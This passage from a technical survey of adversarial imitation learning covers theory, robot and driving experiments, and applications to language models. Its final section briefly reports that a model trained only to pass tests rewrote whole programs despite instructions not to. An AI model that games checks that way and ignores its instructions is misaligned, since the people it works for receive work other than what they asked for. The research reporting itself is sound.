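2. For each reward in the class, compare the total on that episode with the average total on the demonstrations. Choose the next reward with a low-regret method that takes all past comparisons into account.
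3. Keep every model of the dynamics that explains the practice data almost as well as the best one does.
4. Choose a policy and one of the remaining models together, so as to make the total under the current reward as high as possible.

Choosing the most favourable model in step 4 makes the algorithm optimistic. This search is very hard in general, so the practical version trains a handful of neural network models instead.

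In the table's bound on demonstrations, σ_E² is the variance of the expert's episode total under whichever reward in the class makes it largest. The theorem also has a term of order log|R|/ε, which the table leaves out. Li and colleagues call this a second-order bound because it depends on a variance. If the totals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for values between 0 and 1, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 2,600 × log|R| demonstrations, ignoring constants. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes 125 × log|R|.

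The bound on K has the same form, with a term in σ²/ε² and another in 1/ε. But here σ² is the largest variance among all the policies the algorithm might try, so a little practice is enough only if poor policies also get predictable results. The low-regret method adds a further term of order 1/ε², which remains even when nothing in the task is random.

These variances include randomness in the environment, whereas Foster and colleagues' σ² for cloning measures only randomness in the expert's choices. For example, a driver might always do the same thing in the same situation but meet red lights at random. Cloning keeps its 1/ε rate because the clone only has to match the driver's actions. MB-AIL's rate is 1/ε² because it compares total rewards, which depend partly on the lights. But if the reward class contains a single reward, MB-AIL needs no demonstrations, since the problem is then ordinary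 reinforcement learning.

### What demonstrations teach and what practice teaches

Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds, using a task in which the first action has two parts. One part affects the chance of reaching a place where rewards are available instead of a dead end, and the other determines how large the reward is. The learner can discover through practice how to avoid the dead end, but it never sees rewards, so it can learn which choice gives the larger reward only from the expert.

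On tasks of this kind, any method needs at least on the order of σ_E²/ε² demonstrations, however many practice episodes it uses. It also needs on the order of σ² (log|P|)² e^(−N)/ε² practice episodes. The factor e^(−N) appears because the expert's actions also show how to avoid the dead end, so each extra demonstration reduces the number of practice episodes needed.

Li and colleagues conclude that MB-AIL makes the best possible use of practice, up to logarithmic factors, when there are few demonstrations, but this case is narrow. With σ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the lower bound on N is roughly 2,000 to 4,000, ignoring constants, and at that point e^(−N) makes the bound on K negligible. The result therefore shows that practice can't replace demonstrations. It doesn't show that a learner with enough demonstrations also has to practise, and cloning shows that such a learner can do without practice.

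In experiments with 64 demonstrations, the neural network version of MB-AIL did about as well as OPT-AIL on two simpler robots and far better on a simulated humanoid. On the humanoid, the expert scored 5,885, MB-AIL 5,816, OPT-AIL 2,014, GAIL 1,614 and cloning 343. MB-AIL also reached its best performance in fewer steps than OPT-AIL; on the humanoid, it took about 90,000 steps and OPT-AIL about 220,000. Each result is an average over only three runs, but the gap on the humanoid is much larger than the variation between runs.

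It is harder to test whether rewards are simpler to learn than policies. On the simulated walker, halving the width of the reward network hardly changed the score, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced it from 4,170 to 705. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that log|R| is smaller than log|Π|. But Ho and Ermon trained GAIL with policy networks of 100 units per layer, so the drop may have more to do with this training setup than with how complicated walking is.

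### Faster rates for other measures of error

For the ordinary imitation gap, all the practice bounds in the table grow as 1/ε². Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε for both N and K, even for experts who vary. They did this by adding two penalties to the objective, one that grows with the square of the reward and another that grows with the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy.

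A small example shows why a squared penalty helps. Let x be the difference between the expert's and the learner's share of left turns, and let r be the reward for a left turn. Without a penalty, the discriminator maximizes x·r by setting r to 1 or −1 to match the sign of x. A sampling error e can flip the apparent sign, and the loss can then be as large as 2|e|. With a penalty of αr²/2, the best reward is x/α. The same error shifts the chosen reward only slightly, to (x + e)/α, and the loss is e²/(2α). Since sampling errors shrink as 1/√N, this loss shrinks as 1/N. The penalty on the policy similarly reduces the effect of planning errors, which gives the 1/K part of the bound.

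However, the theorem bounds the discriminator's best penalized score rather than the ordinary gap. In the example, this score is x²/(2α), so with α = 1, a learner whose share of left turns is off by 0.01 gets a score of only 0.00005. Converting the score back into a difference in behaviour takes a square root, which turns 1/N into 1/√N again. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, their rates don't carry over directly to the ordinary gap because the penalties bias the solution. Smaller penalties reduce the bias, but parts of the bound grow in inverse proportion to them. The result is most useful for training with fixed penalties, which many practical methods use anyway.

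Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error by the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of d features and that training includes an entropy bonus. Under these assumptions, they prove that the gap between the learner's error and that of the best policy in the class shrinks as 1/N. The gap is of order d/N in the simplest case, where the environment is deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly. In other cases, part of the divergence may remain however large N is.

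This criterion is demanding because two policies with nearly the same distribution of trips earn nearly the same total under any bounded reward, whether or not that reward is in the class. For a variable expert, though, the conversion to reward again involves a square root. The theorem also assumes access to the environment's dynamics, so K does not appear in it. Cloning achieves the same d/N rate when d features are enough to describe the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that cloning by maximum likelihood is a special case of their adversarial method, in which the rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies' action probabilities.

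### Starting from a clone

Another way to reduce the practice GAIL needs is to start it from a policy trained by behavioural cloning instead of a random one. Experimenters have repeatedly found that this helps little, because the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* attributes this to the reward, which still starts out random and steers the policy away from what it learned.

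The proposed algorithm, CoPT-AIL, also takes its first reward from the clone, by setting r(s,a) = log π_clone(a|s). At the fork, a perfect clone gives rewards of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for right. This isn't the true reward, but it can rank policies in the same way. The theory assumes an expert that favours actions with higher long-term value but keeps some randomness. For such an expert,

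log π_E(a|s) = r*(s,a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)],

where V(s) is the value of being in state s and s′ is the next state. When one adds this up over a trip, each value added at one step cancels, on average, against the value subtracted at the next. Only the value of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every policy.

The paper keeps the ordinary imitation gap as its criterion. The part of the gap caused by a bad initial reward now shrinks in proportion to 1/(KN) instead of 1/K. The error from having few demonstrations still shrinks only as 1/√N, so pretraining reduces the amount of practice needed but not the number of demonstrations. The bound also contains a constant C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. C can be enormous if the clone drifts onto a verge that the expert almost never visits, which is the kind of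 mistake adversarial training is supposed to correct.

On eight simulated control tasks, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods, and on four of them it needed much less practice to come close to the expert. Starting from a cloned policy alone was about as slow as starting from scratch.

### Whether neural networks reach the equilibrium

The regret arguments assume that each player can carry out its step. Ho and Ermon's proof relied on the players' problems having a bowl or dome shape. With neural networks, neither the policy's problem nor the discriminator's has that shape, so training could cycle or get stuck. In early 2020, Chen, Wang and colleagues proved only that GAIL reaches a stationary point, where small changes to either network no longer help but the solution may still be far from the best one.

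Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for an algorithm that alternates one policy update with one reward update, using networks with a single hidden layer. After T rounds, the average policy's largest shortfall from the expert, over all rewards the discriminator can express, is of order 1/√T, plus a bias from any penalty on the reward. The proof relies on the weights of a very wide network barely moving during training. The network's output is then almost linear in its weights, which makes the discriminator's problem almost concave.

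The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow as T⁶, where T is the number of training rounds. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and therefore about 4,000 times as many units. For T = 500, the length of the GAIL run described earlier, T⁶ is about 16 quadrillion. The number of recorded state-action pairs in each update must also grow in proportion to T, so the theorem doesn't cover training to convergence on a small, fixed set of demonstrations.

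Zhang and colleagues also assume that the dynamics are close to linear in a rich set of features, and that every policy during training visits the expert's states often enough. The second assumption removes the need to explore. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an untrained driving policy that leaves the road within seconds and so rarely reaches the far end of the route.

Convergence results for other versions of the method are also restricted. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) covers training that reuses old experience, as most current programs do, but its guarantee covers only finite sets of states. OPT-AIL and MB-AIL allow general function classes and do explore, but their theorems assume that the optimization in each round succeeds, at least approximately. The earlier bound for GAIL contained a term, ε̂, for how far training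 stops short of the best available policy. None of these theorems gives a useful limit on ε̂ for GAIL with ordinary networks and a few demonstrations.

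## Experiments on simulated robots and human drivers

Researchers have to find out by experiment how close ordinary GAIL training comes to the expert. Most of these experiments use simulators, where researchers hide the true reward from the learner but know it themselves, so they can measure the imitation gap directly.

### The 2016 benchmark

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six involved simulated bodies, ranging from Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, to Humanoid, a walking figure whose state consists of 376 numbers. The expert demonstrations came from programs that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

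Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two apprenticeship methods, one from Abbeel and Ng and one from Syed and Schapire. Both apprenticeship methods use rewards that are weighted sums of features. All the methods used the same policy network architecture, and GAIL had the same amount of interaction with the simulated environment as the apprenticeship methods. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 is the expert's score. Each cell gives the result with the fewest demonstrations, then with the most.

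| Simulated body | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4, 18 | 82, 98 | −61, 89 |
| HalfCheetah | 4, 25 | −4, 84 | 101, 108 |
| Hopper | 4, 25 | 1, 95 | 101, 100 |
| Walker | 4, 25 | 0, 24 | 73, 102 |
| Ant | 4, 25 | 39, 77 | 76, 98 |
| Humanoid | 80, 240 | 13, 59 | 107, 108 |

On every simulated robot except Reacher, GAIL scored at least 70 regardless of how many demonstrations it had. On Humanoid, it outscored the expert, while behavioural cloning never reached 60.

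Four demonstrations contain 200 state-action pairs. In the driving example, one term of Xu and colleagues' bound alone required about 212,000 pairs to reduce the gap to 5% of the maximum score. The tasks differ, but a thousandfold discrepancy shows how loose the worst-case bounds are here. The argument about mistakes that the learner can't undo may explain part of this discrepancy on Hopper and Walker, where an episode ends when the robot falls, but it applies less obviously to HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to full length.

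On Reacher, by contrast, behavioural cloning beat GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random actions, and its results varied widely. Adding a small entropy bonus raised its score from −61 to 28, still far below cloning's 82. Cloning's errors probably have less chance to compound on this task because the robot arm can't fall and can correct a reach that starts in slightly the wrong direction.

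The apprenticeship methods balanced the pole perfectly after one demonstration, while cloning scored only 72 points out of 200. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions, however many demonstrations they were given. This fits the theoretical concern about narrow reward classes, since weighted sums of a few features may not capture what makes the expert's gait work.

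GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but not the amount of practice in the simulator. Ho and Ermon report that it generally needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning needed to train the experts from the true reward. Their Humanoid run took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 decisions, or 75 million in total. In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, GAIL was given 64 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid and reached only about a quarter of the expert's score, which may be mainly because it had less practice than in Ho and Ermon's run.

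A high score also doesn't mean the copy is exact. The Humanoid expert averaged 9,575 points, with a standard deviation of 1,751 between episodes. GAIL, trained on 240 demonstrations, averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of only 61, so it didn't reproduce the expert's bad episodes as an exact copy would have.

On Walker with four demonstrations, GAIL averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. A robot that walked as well as the expert in seven episodes out of ten and fell almost immediately in the other three would produce roughly these figures. Each result for the larger robots comes from 50 episodes of one trained policy, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 89 with 11 demonstrations to 19 with 18, which suggests that the differences between runs were large.

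### Which design choices matter

Later tests were less favourable to GAIL. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave every method the same tuning budget. On their version of Hopper, cloning scored 1,006 and GAIL scored 13, while the recordings averaged 1,078. Cloning also beat GAIL on Ant and HalfCheetah, and neither did well on Walker.

Two differences from the 2016 benchmark help explain this. Arulkumaran and Lillrank kept only every twentieth of the million recorded steps, but that still left them up to 50,000 state-action pairs instead of a few hundred. The bound on cloning's error shrinks faster than the bound on GAIL's as data accumulate, so one would expect cloning to catch up. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also used a weak reinforcement learning algorithm to improve GAIL's policy. Even with the true reward, the algorithm reached only about half the recordings' average score on Walker.

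Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, studied such details by writing a program with more than 50 adjustable choices and training over 500,000 agents with random settings. The tasks used five of the bodies from the 2016 benchmark and a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, again with only every twentieth step kept. For each option, such as a particular reward formula, they reported the score that only the best 5% of settings exceeded. This is about what someone could expect from trying 13 random settings and keeping the best.

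Some choices that papers often treat as details were among the most important. Rescaling the inputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The discount factor also had a large effect, and values between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on every task. Algorithms that reuse old experience needed much less interaction with the environment than PPO, which mostly uses fresh experience.

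How episode endings are handled matters for interpreting the older results. On tasks where episodes vary in length, GAIL's reward, −log D, did much better than the alternatives when the software gave zero reward after the end. This advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues treated the end as a state with a learned reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues proposed. Orsini's group concluded that the earlier advantage came largely from the bias towards long episodes and not from imitation. The same bias may have raised GAIL's 2016 scores on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, because staying upright for longer also raises the true score, but it could not have raised the score on HalfCheetah.

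The results mostly agree with the theoretical case for restricting the discriminator to a limited set of functions. A discriminator with a single hidden layer worked best on all tasks. Restricting it further also helped on the harder tasks. Standard methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did nearly as well as penalties designed for adversarial training. Without such restrictions, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. On the four easiest robots, however, well-tuned agents did very well without any explicit restriction.

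The size of the policy network made little difference. This weakens the evidence Li and colleagues found, by narrowing a walker's policy network, that rewards are simpler to describe than policies.

All these comparisons rank agents by the true reward. Someone training an agent to copy a person usually has no such score, and so can't easily tell which of 13 attempts worked best. The published results therefore show what GAIL can achieve when tuned using the true reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without.

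### Human demonstrations

For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from a trained program and from a person controlling the hand. The settings that worked best differed between the two sources.

| Choice | Program's demonstrations | Person's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Discriminator's input | states and actions | states only |
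| Discriminator's size and learning rate | larger and faster | smaller and slower |
| Benefit from restricting the discriminator | smaller | larger |

The last two rows suggest that the discriminator is more prone to rely on quirks in the demonstrations when they are human recordings. Orsini and colleagues propose several reasons why such recordings are harder to copy.

For example, a person may pause for 20 steps before reaching for the door handle, while the state stays the same. The recordings then contain 20 idle actions and one reach in that state. A policy that depends only on the current state can match these frequencies by reaching with probability 1/21 at each step. It will wait 20 steps on average, but about once in 20 attempts it will wait 60 or more. A policy that always took the most common action would never reach for the handle.

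The first of these policies can match the person's occupancy measure exactly, so its imitation gap is zero under every reward that depends only on the state and action. It still doesn't behave like the person, whose choice depends on how long they have already waited. This case also violates the realizability assumption in theorems about cloning, because no policy that depends only on the current state can represent the person's rule.

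The recordings also varied in length because the person decided when the task was finished, whereas the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. It might therefore have to make the same movements at a different speed, which could explain why hiding the actions from the discriminator helped. After opening the door, the learner also had to keep acting in situations that the person never recorded.

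GAIL's reward may have worked better than AIRL's because the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind it has an upper limit. The reverse KL divergence, which Orsini and colleagues associate with AIRL's reward, can be infinite, which makes it a less sensible target when an exact match is impossible.

Finally, the score didn't quite measure what the person was trying to do. The simulator gave the highest reward for a fully open door, but the person might stop slightly earlier. Some hammering demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures. Copying these faithfully would lower the learner's score.

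The results cast doubt on using machine-made demonstrations as a substitute for human ones, though two tasks are too few to say how much harder human data is in general. The experts in the 2016 benchmark chose actions based only on the current state, and they were trained on the same reward that Ho and Ermon used for scoring. Those experiments nearly meet the theorems' assumptions. People often violate these assumptions, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well GAIL copies people.

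### One car in recorded traffic

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) used recordings of human drivers on two stretches of Californian highway, each about half a kilometre long and recorded for 45 minutes. In a simulator that replayed this traffic, the learner controlled one car, adjusting its acceleration and steering ten times a second. The learner's input was 51 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distances to nearby cars.

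To test each method, the researchers simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each. They measured how far the car strayed from the path of the human driver it replaced, how often it crashed or left the road, and how closely its overall driving behaviour matched that of human drivers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in position and speed over about 2 seconds | cloning did best |
| Error in position and speed over longer periods | GAIL did best |
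| Time off the road | much lower for GAIL than for cloning |
| Collisions | fewer for GAIL than for cloning |
| Lane changes | GAIL was closest to the human rate |
| Hard braking | GAIL did it less often than people |
| Steering and changes in acceleration | GAIL matched people poorly |

The first two rows fit the theory, in which a clone's errors build up as the car drifts. Memory of earlier observations improved GAIL's policies but mostly didn't help the clones, so a lack of memory wasn't the main cause of the clones' drift.

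GAIL's best policy did poorly on steering because it kept switching between slight left and right turns on straight stretches. A passenger would have noticed the switching, but it hardly affected the position error, and the policy's average action was similar to a person's.

Part of GAIL's advantage at staying on the road may come from reward bias. Kuefler and colleagues used the reward formula that is never negative, and they ended an episode early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed. Even an uninformative discriminator would then have encouraged the car to stay on the road as long as possible. They did not test a constant reward, so the size of this effect is unknown.

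The collision rates are also hard to interpret. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths and reacted to the learner only by braking when they were about to hit it from behind. A hand-written driving program that should never collide crashed about as often as GAIL's best policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare on these two roads than of how often the learner would crash in real traffic.

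### Traffic made of copies

One use of these driver models is to fill a simulator with realistic traffic for testing self-driving cars, which requires running many copies at once. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, found that a policy trained to control one car got rapidly worse as it controlled more of the traffic. During training, the other cars had replayed recordings of human driving. When copies of the policy replaced them, each copy made small errors that disturbed the cars around it. The policy therefore faced distribution shift even though the road and the rules of motion were the same.

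PS-GAIL trains one shared policy to control many cars together. Training starts with a few cars and adds ten more every 200 rounds, because the traffic changes whenever the policy does. With 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the human drivers' paths than single-car GAIL over 20 seconds and had fewer collisions, hard stops and departures from the road. Its performance still declined as the number of cars increased, but much more slowly than single-car GAIL's.

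PS-GAIL assumes that all drivers have the same reward and that this reward doesn't depend on what other drivers do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of real traffic. For example, a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes two further changes. The first adds penalties for colliding, leaving the road and braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, with the braking penalty half as large as the other two. In one version, the penalties for leaving the road and braking hard start small and grow as the car approaches the road's edge or the braking threshold, which provides some warning. The penalties reduced all three problems and brought the cars closer to the recorded paths. However, they make the method less purely imitative, because their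 sizes reflect the designers' preferences.

The second change deals with differences between drivers. A policy trained to match a mixture of recordings from many people may not drive like any of them. The test used four types of simulated driver: aggressive, passive, fast but keeping a distance, and slow but tailgating. When plain GAIL took over from one of these drivers in the middle of a trip, it kept to the driver's style for about 10 seconds, then drifted towards an average. Burn-InfoGAIL, a version that first infers the style from the preceding seconds of driving, had the lowest error in speed and position over 30 seconds. This shows that the method can separate four fixed, clear-cut styles, but real drivers may not fall into such types.

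The review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) also points out that GAIL produces a policy rather than a reusable reward, so it offers no way to learn how the same driver would behave in situations beyond those in training.

### City streets

The largest of these driving studies comes from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) used recordings of more than 100,000 miles driven by Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco as training data, divided into 10 million segments of 10 seconds each.

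Waymo researchers used model-based GAIL (MGAIL). Ordinary GAIL has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to better results. In Waymo's simulator, an action is the change in the car's state, so the researchers could use calculus to work out how each policy weight affects the whole segment. This makes the updates less noisy, but the simulated car can move in ways a real car can't. A separate planning program chooses a route and gives it to the policy.

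A drive on any of the 82,198 test segments counted as a success if the car followed its route without colliding or leaving the road. For the results in the table, all the learners received the route, and other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

| Driver | Success | Collision | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert | 98.6% | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Cloning | 94.2% | 4.60% | 0.75% |
| MGAIL | 97.5% | 1.20% | 0.77% |
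| MGAIL and cloning combined | 98.2% | 0.77% | 0.37% |

Unlike in the highway study, cloning left the road about as rarely as MGAIL. The much larger dataset may explain this, but so may the short driving segments, which lasted only 10 seconds. MGAIL was clearly better at avoiding collisions. The best policy minimized a weighted sum of the adversarial and cloning objectives, with more weight on the adversarial one. Each method made up for weaknesses in the other, although the theory mostly treats them as alternatives.

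Bronstein and colleagues report that this policy reached 99.6% of the expert's success rate. But it collided once every 22 minutes of simulated driving, about 15 times as often as the expert. The success rates were close because most of the expert's failures were departures from the planned route, which the policy made less often. The imitation gap would therefore be much larger if measured by collisions than by success rate.

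Some of these collisions occurred because the recorded traffic could not react to the car. For a smaller set of 4,406 segments in busy traffic, the researchers sent the car along routes that the expert had not taken. With recorded traffic, the best policy collided in 14.1% of segments. When the eight nearest road users could react, the figure fell to 7.3%. The policy controlling those road users had also been trained with MGAIL and cloning, so the realism of this test depends on how well that policy imitates real road users.

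The unfamiliar routes also made driving harder. On segments that offered more than one route, with recorded traffic, the best policy succeeded 97.1% of the time on the expert's route and 89.7% on another, compared with 92.2% and 80.3% for cloning. Policies that didn't receive the route mostly went the way the expert had gone, apparently taking cues from the surrounding traffic. Kuefler and colleagues had found a similar problem on the highway, where policies that received the car's previous action as an input relied on it too heavily.

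To study rarer situations, Bronstein and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which segments were likely to produce a collision or near miss. All the drivers, including the expert, did worse on the segments the classifier rated most difficult, and MGAIL's advantage over cloning was largest on those segments. Such tests can find weaknesses that don't show up in average results, but only in recorded situations that resemble earlier failures.

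The number of test segments also limits how low a collision rate the test can establish. If a policy had no collisions in any of the 82,198 segments, and the segments were independent, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate would be about one in 27,000 segments, or one every 76 hours of driving.

### Copying a large robot policy

In 2026, researchers applied adversarial imitation to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The expert being imitated in this work is often another model. If a company lets outsiders run its model but hides the probabilities it assigns to actions, the outsiders can record demonstrations but can't use training methods that need those probabilities.

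Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, train a learner with 7 billion parameters to put an object on a plate with a simulated arm. The expert is a model with the same architecture, trained further by reinforcement learning. They recorded 1,280 of the expert's episodes before the learner's training began and kept only 12,800 snapshots of the arm's eight joint positions. A small discriminator learns to tell these snapshots from the learner's, and the learner earns more reward when its joint positions look like the expert's. It receives no reward for completing the task.

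The learner already had some training on other demonstrations. The table compares its starting point with the best result from TAD and with a method that can look up the expert's action probabilities throughout training.

| Policy | Object on the plate at some point | Object on the plate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learner before training | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| TAD | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Training with the expert's probabilities | 81.6% | 59.4% |
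| Expert | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Each figure comes from 256 test episodes, so a difference of 5 points could be due to chance. However, TAD needed 76,800 practice episodes, compared with 15,360 for the method with access to probabilities. As in Ho and Ermon's experiments, TAD reduces only what the learner needs from the expert.

The early versions failed. When the discriminator saw both states and actions, it classified almost every example correctly within a few steps, but the learner succeeded only 25.4% of the time. Making the discriminator weaker didn't help. Success rose to 68.8% in a run that used the same type of discriminator as an earlier, unsuccessful version but a much higher learning rate for the policy. The runs also differed in length, so they don't isolate the cause, but they suggest that the problem was the optimization rather than a lack of information in the demonstrations. The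 bounds for GAIL leave this optimization error as an unknown, ε̂.

Zhu and Wang didn't train a clone on the same 1,280 episodes, so their result shows that adversarial training can improve a large robot policy, but not that it improves one more than cloning would. They also tested only one task and didn't repeat the training with different random starts. Zhu and Wang describe two related methods from 2026. FA-OPD, by Wan and colleagues, combines an adversarial reward with a supervised loss, much as Waymo did. EF-GAIfO, by Takebayashi and colleagues, learns from an expert with a different body, and its tests include real robots running policies trained in simulation.

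In at least one episode, the gap between the table's two columns arose because the learner put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The discriminator had data only on the arm's joints, not the object, so it could not penalize this directly. But the expert's success rate also falls by 16.5 points between the columns, compared with 18 for the learner, so some of the learner's failures may be accurate copies of the expert's.

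## Experiments on language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied adversarial imitation to language models. Their work comes close to the question-answering system that Taylor and colleagues imagined in 2016. The terms of imitation learning apply directly to language models.

| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt and the text so far |
| Action | the next token (a word or part of a word) |
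| Environment | adds the chosen token to the text |
| Horizon | the number of tokens in the answer |
| Demonstration | a prompt with the expert's answer |
| Behavioural cloning | supervised fine-tuning |

In text generation, unlike in driving, the effect of each action is known exactly. The model can practise by writing answers, without a simulator or risk, although this takes a lot of computing. Fine-tuning, usually with the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed, needs no such practice, but the model can drift from the expert's behaviour when it has to continue its own text instead of the expert's.

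In most of the adversarial methods here, the discriminator compares complete answers to the same prompt instead of single state-action pairs.

### Copying a model from its answers

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained five open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that outsiders can query without seeing its token probabilities. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The five models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

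Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) begins with a warm-up, in which the learner trains on the expert's answers by ordinary fine-tuning and the discriminator trains to tell the expert's answers from the learner's. The discriminator is a copy of the learner with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. Adversarial training then repeats three steps.

1. The learner writes eight answers to each prompt.
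2. The discriminator scores them, and a policy update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
3. The discriminator trains on pairs, each made up of the expert's answer and one of the learner's.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that the first answer is the expert's:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

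If the scores are 3 and 2, this probability is 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores need not be comparable between easy and hard prompts. With GAIL's usual classification loss instead, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen learner did only slightly better than fine-tuning.

To measure quality, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, write its own answer to each test prompt and grade both that answer and the learner's. A score of 50 means the two are equally good. GAD beat fine-tuning for all five learners, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the main test. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons.

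The largest learner scored 52.1 after GAD and 50.6 after fine-tuning. The expert scored 51.7, less than the GAD model, so the higher score doesn't show that GAD made a better copy. The fine-tuned model was closer to the expert in answer length, averaging 319 tokens to the expert's 329, while the GAD model averaged 439. It also shared more short word sequences with the expert. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when scoring, so longer answers may account for part of GAD's higher score.

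Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the experiment with two learners and three other judges. For the Qwen learner, GAD's average advantage over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 points under one judge to 1.9 under another. They also measured how often the discriminator identified the expert's answer in a new pair. In one run of GAD, it did so 89% of the time on average, so the learner was still clearly distinguishable from the expert.

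### Learning to reason from demonstrations

People often publish an answer without the reasoning behind it. The tokens of that reasoning are actions missing from the demonstration, like the pedal presses missing from a video of someone driving. Fine-tuning a model that reasons before it answers would require adding up the answer's probability over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical. An adversarial method can let the model generate any reasoning and evaluate only the answer.

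Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, do this with a method called RARO. The same language model acts as both learner and discriminator, and the discriminator also reasons before it decides. The discriminator sees the expert's answer and the learner's side by side, then identifies the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, the learner earns 1 point for fooling the discriminator and 0.6 for a tie, while the discriminator earns 1 point for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie.

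| Task | Expert answers | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: make 24 from four numbers | GPT-5 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath: varied mathematics problems | from the dataset | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | published poems | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The poetry figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the learner's poem to the human one. The Countdown learner had 1.5 billion parameters, and the others had 7 billion.

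The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first, so part of RARO's lead in the table comes from reasoning rather than the discriminator. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning, which was below fine-tuning, and 61.3% with 4,096 tokens. Cai and colleagues also had the untrained model generate reasoning for each expert answer, then fine-tuned on the result. This raised the DeepMath score only to 48.6%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain RARO's lead there.

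*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used demonstrations that include the reasoning. People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and language models wrote those for the medical and scientific questions. The best version of the researchers' method, R-AIRL, beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.1% after fine-tuning and 85.8% with a learned reward given only at the end of each response. When the discriminator scored every token, accuracy fell to 38.4%, which the researchers attribute to noise from its many small errors.

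### Copying people

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) requires the learner both to succeed at the task and to resemble a human. The reward is the result of an automatic check, 0 or 1, multiplied by the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer.

One task was to repair faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. A model trained only to pass the tests rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator added, the share of correct repairs rose from 50% to 65%, and edit sizes were distributed much like those of human edits.

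The second task was to write stories like those of Reddit users, with the preference of a language model judge replacing the automatic check. GPT-5.5 classified 200 stories from each source by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. For each feature, the researchers measured the total variation distance between the model's stories and the human ones. More than half the stories from a model trained only on the judge's preference were ominous, compared with 10% of the human stories. The combined method's stories were much closer to the human ones. Fine-tuning moved the model further from the human distribution because its stories became incoherent and got stuck in loops, as one would expect if small errors compound.

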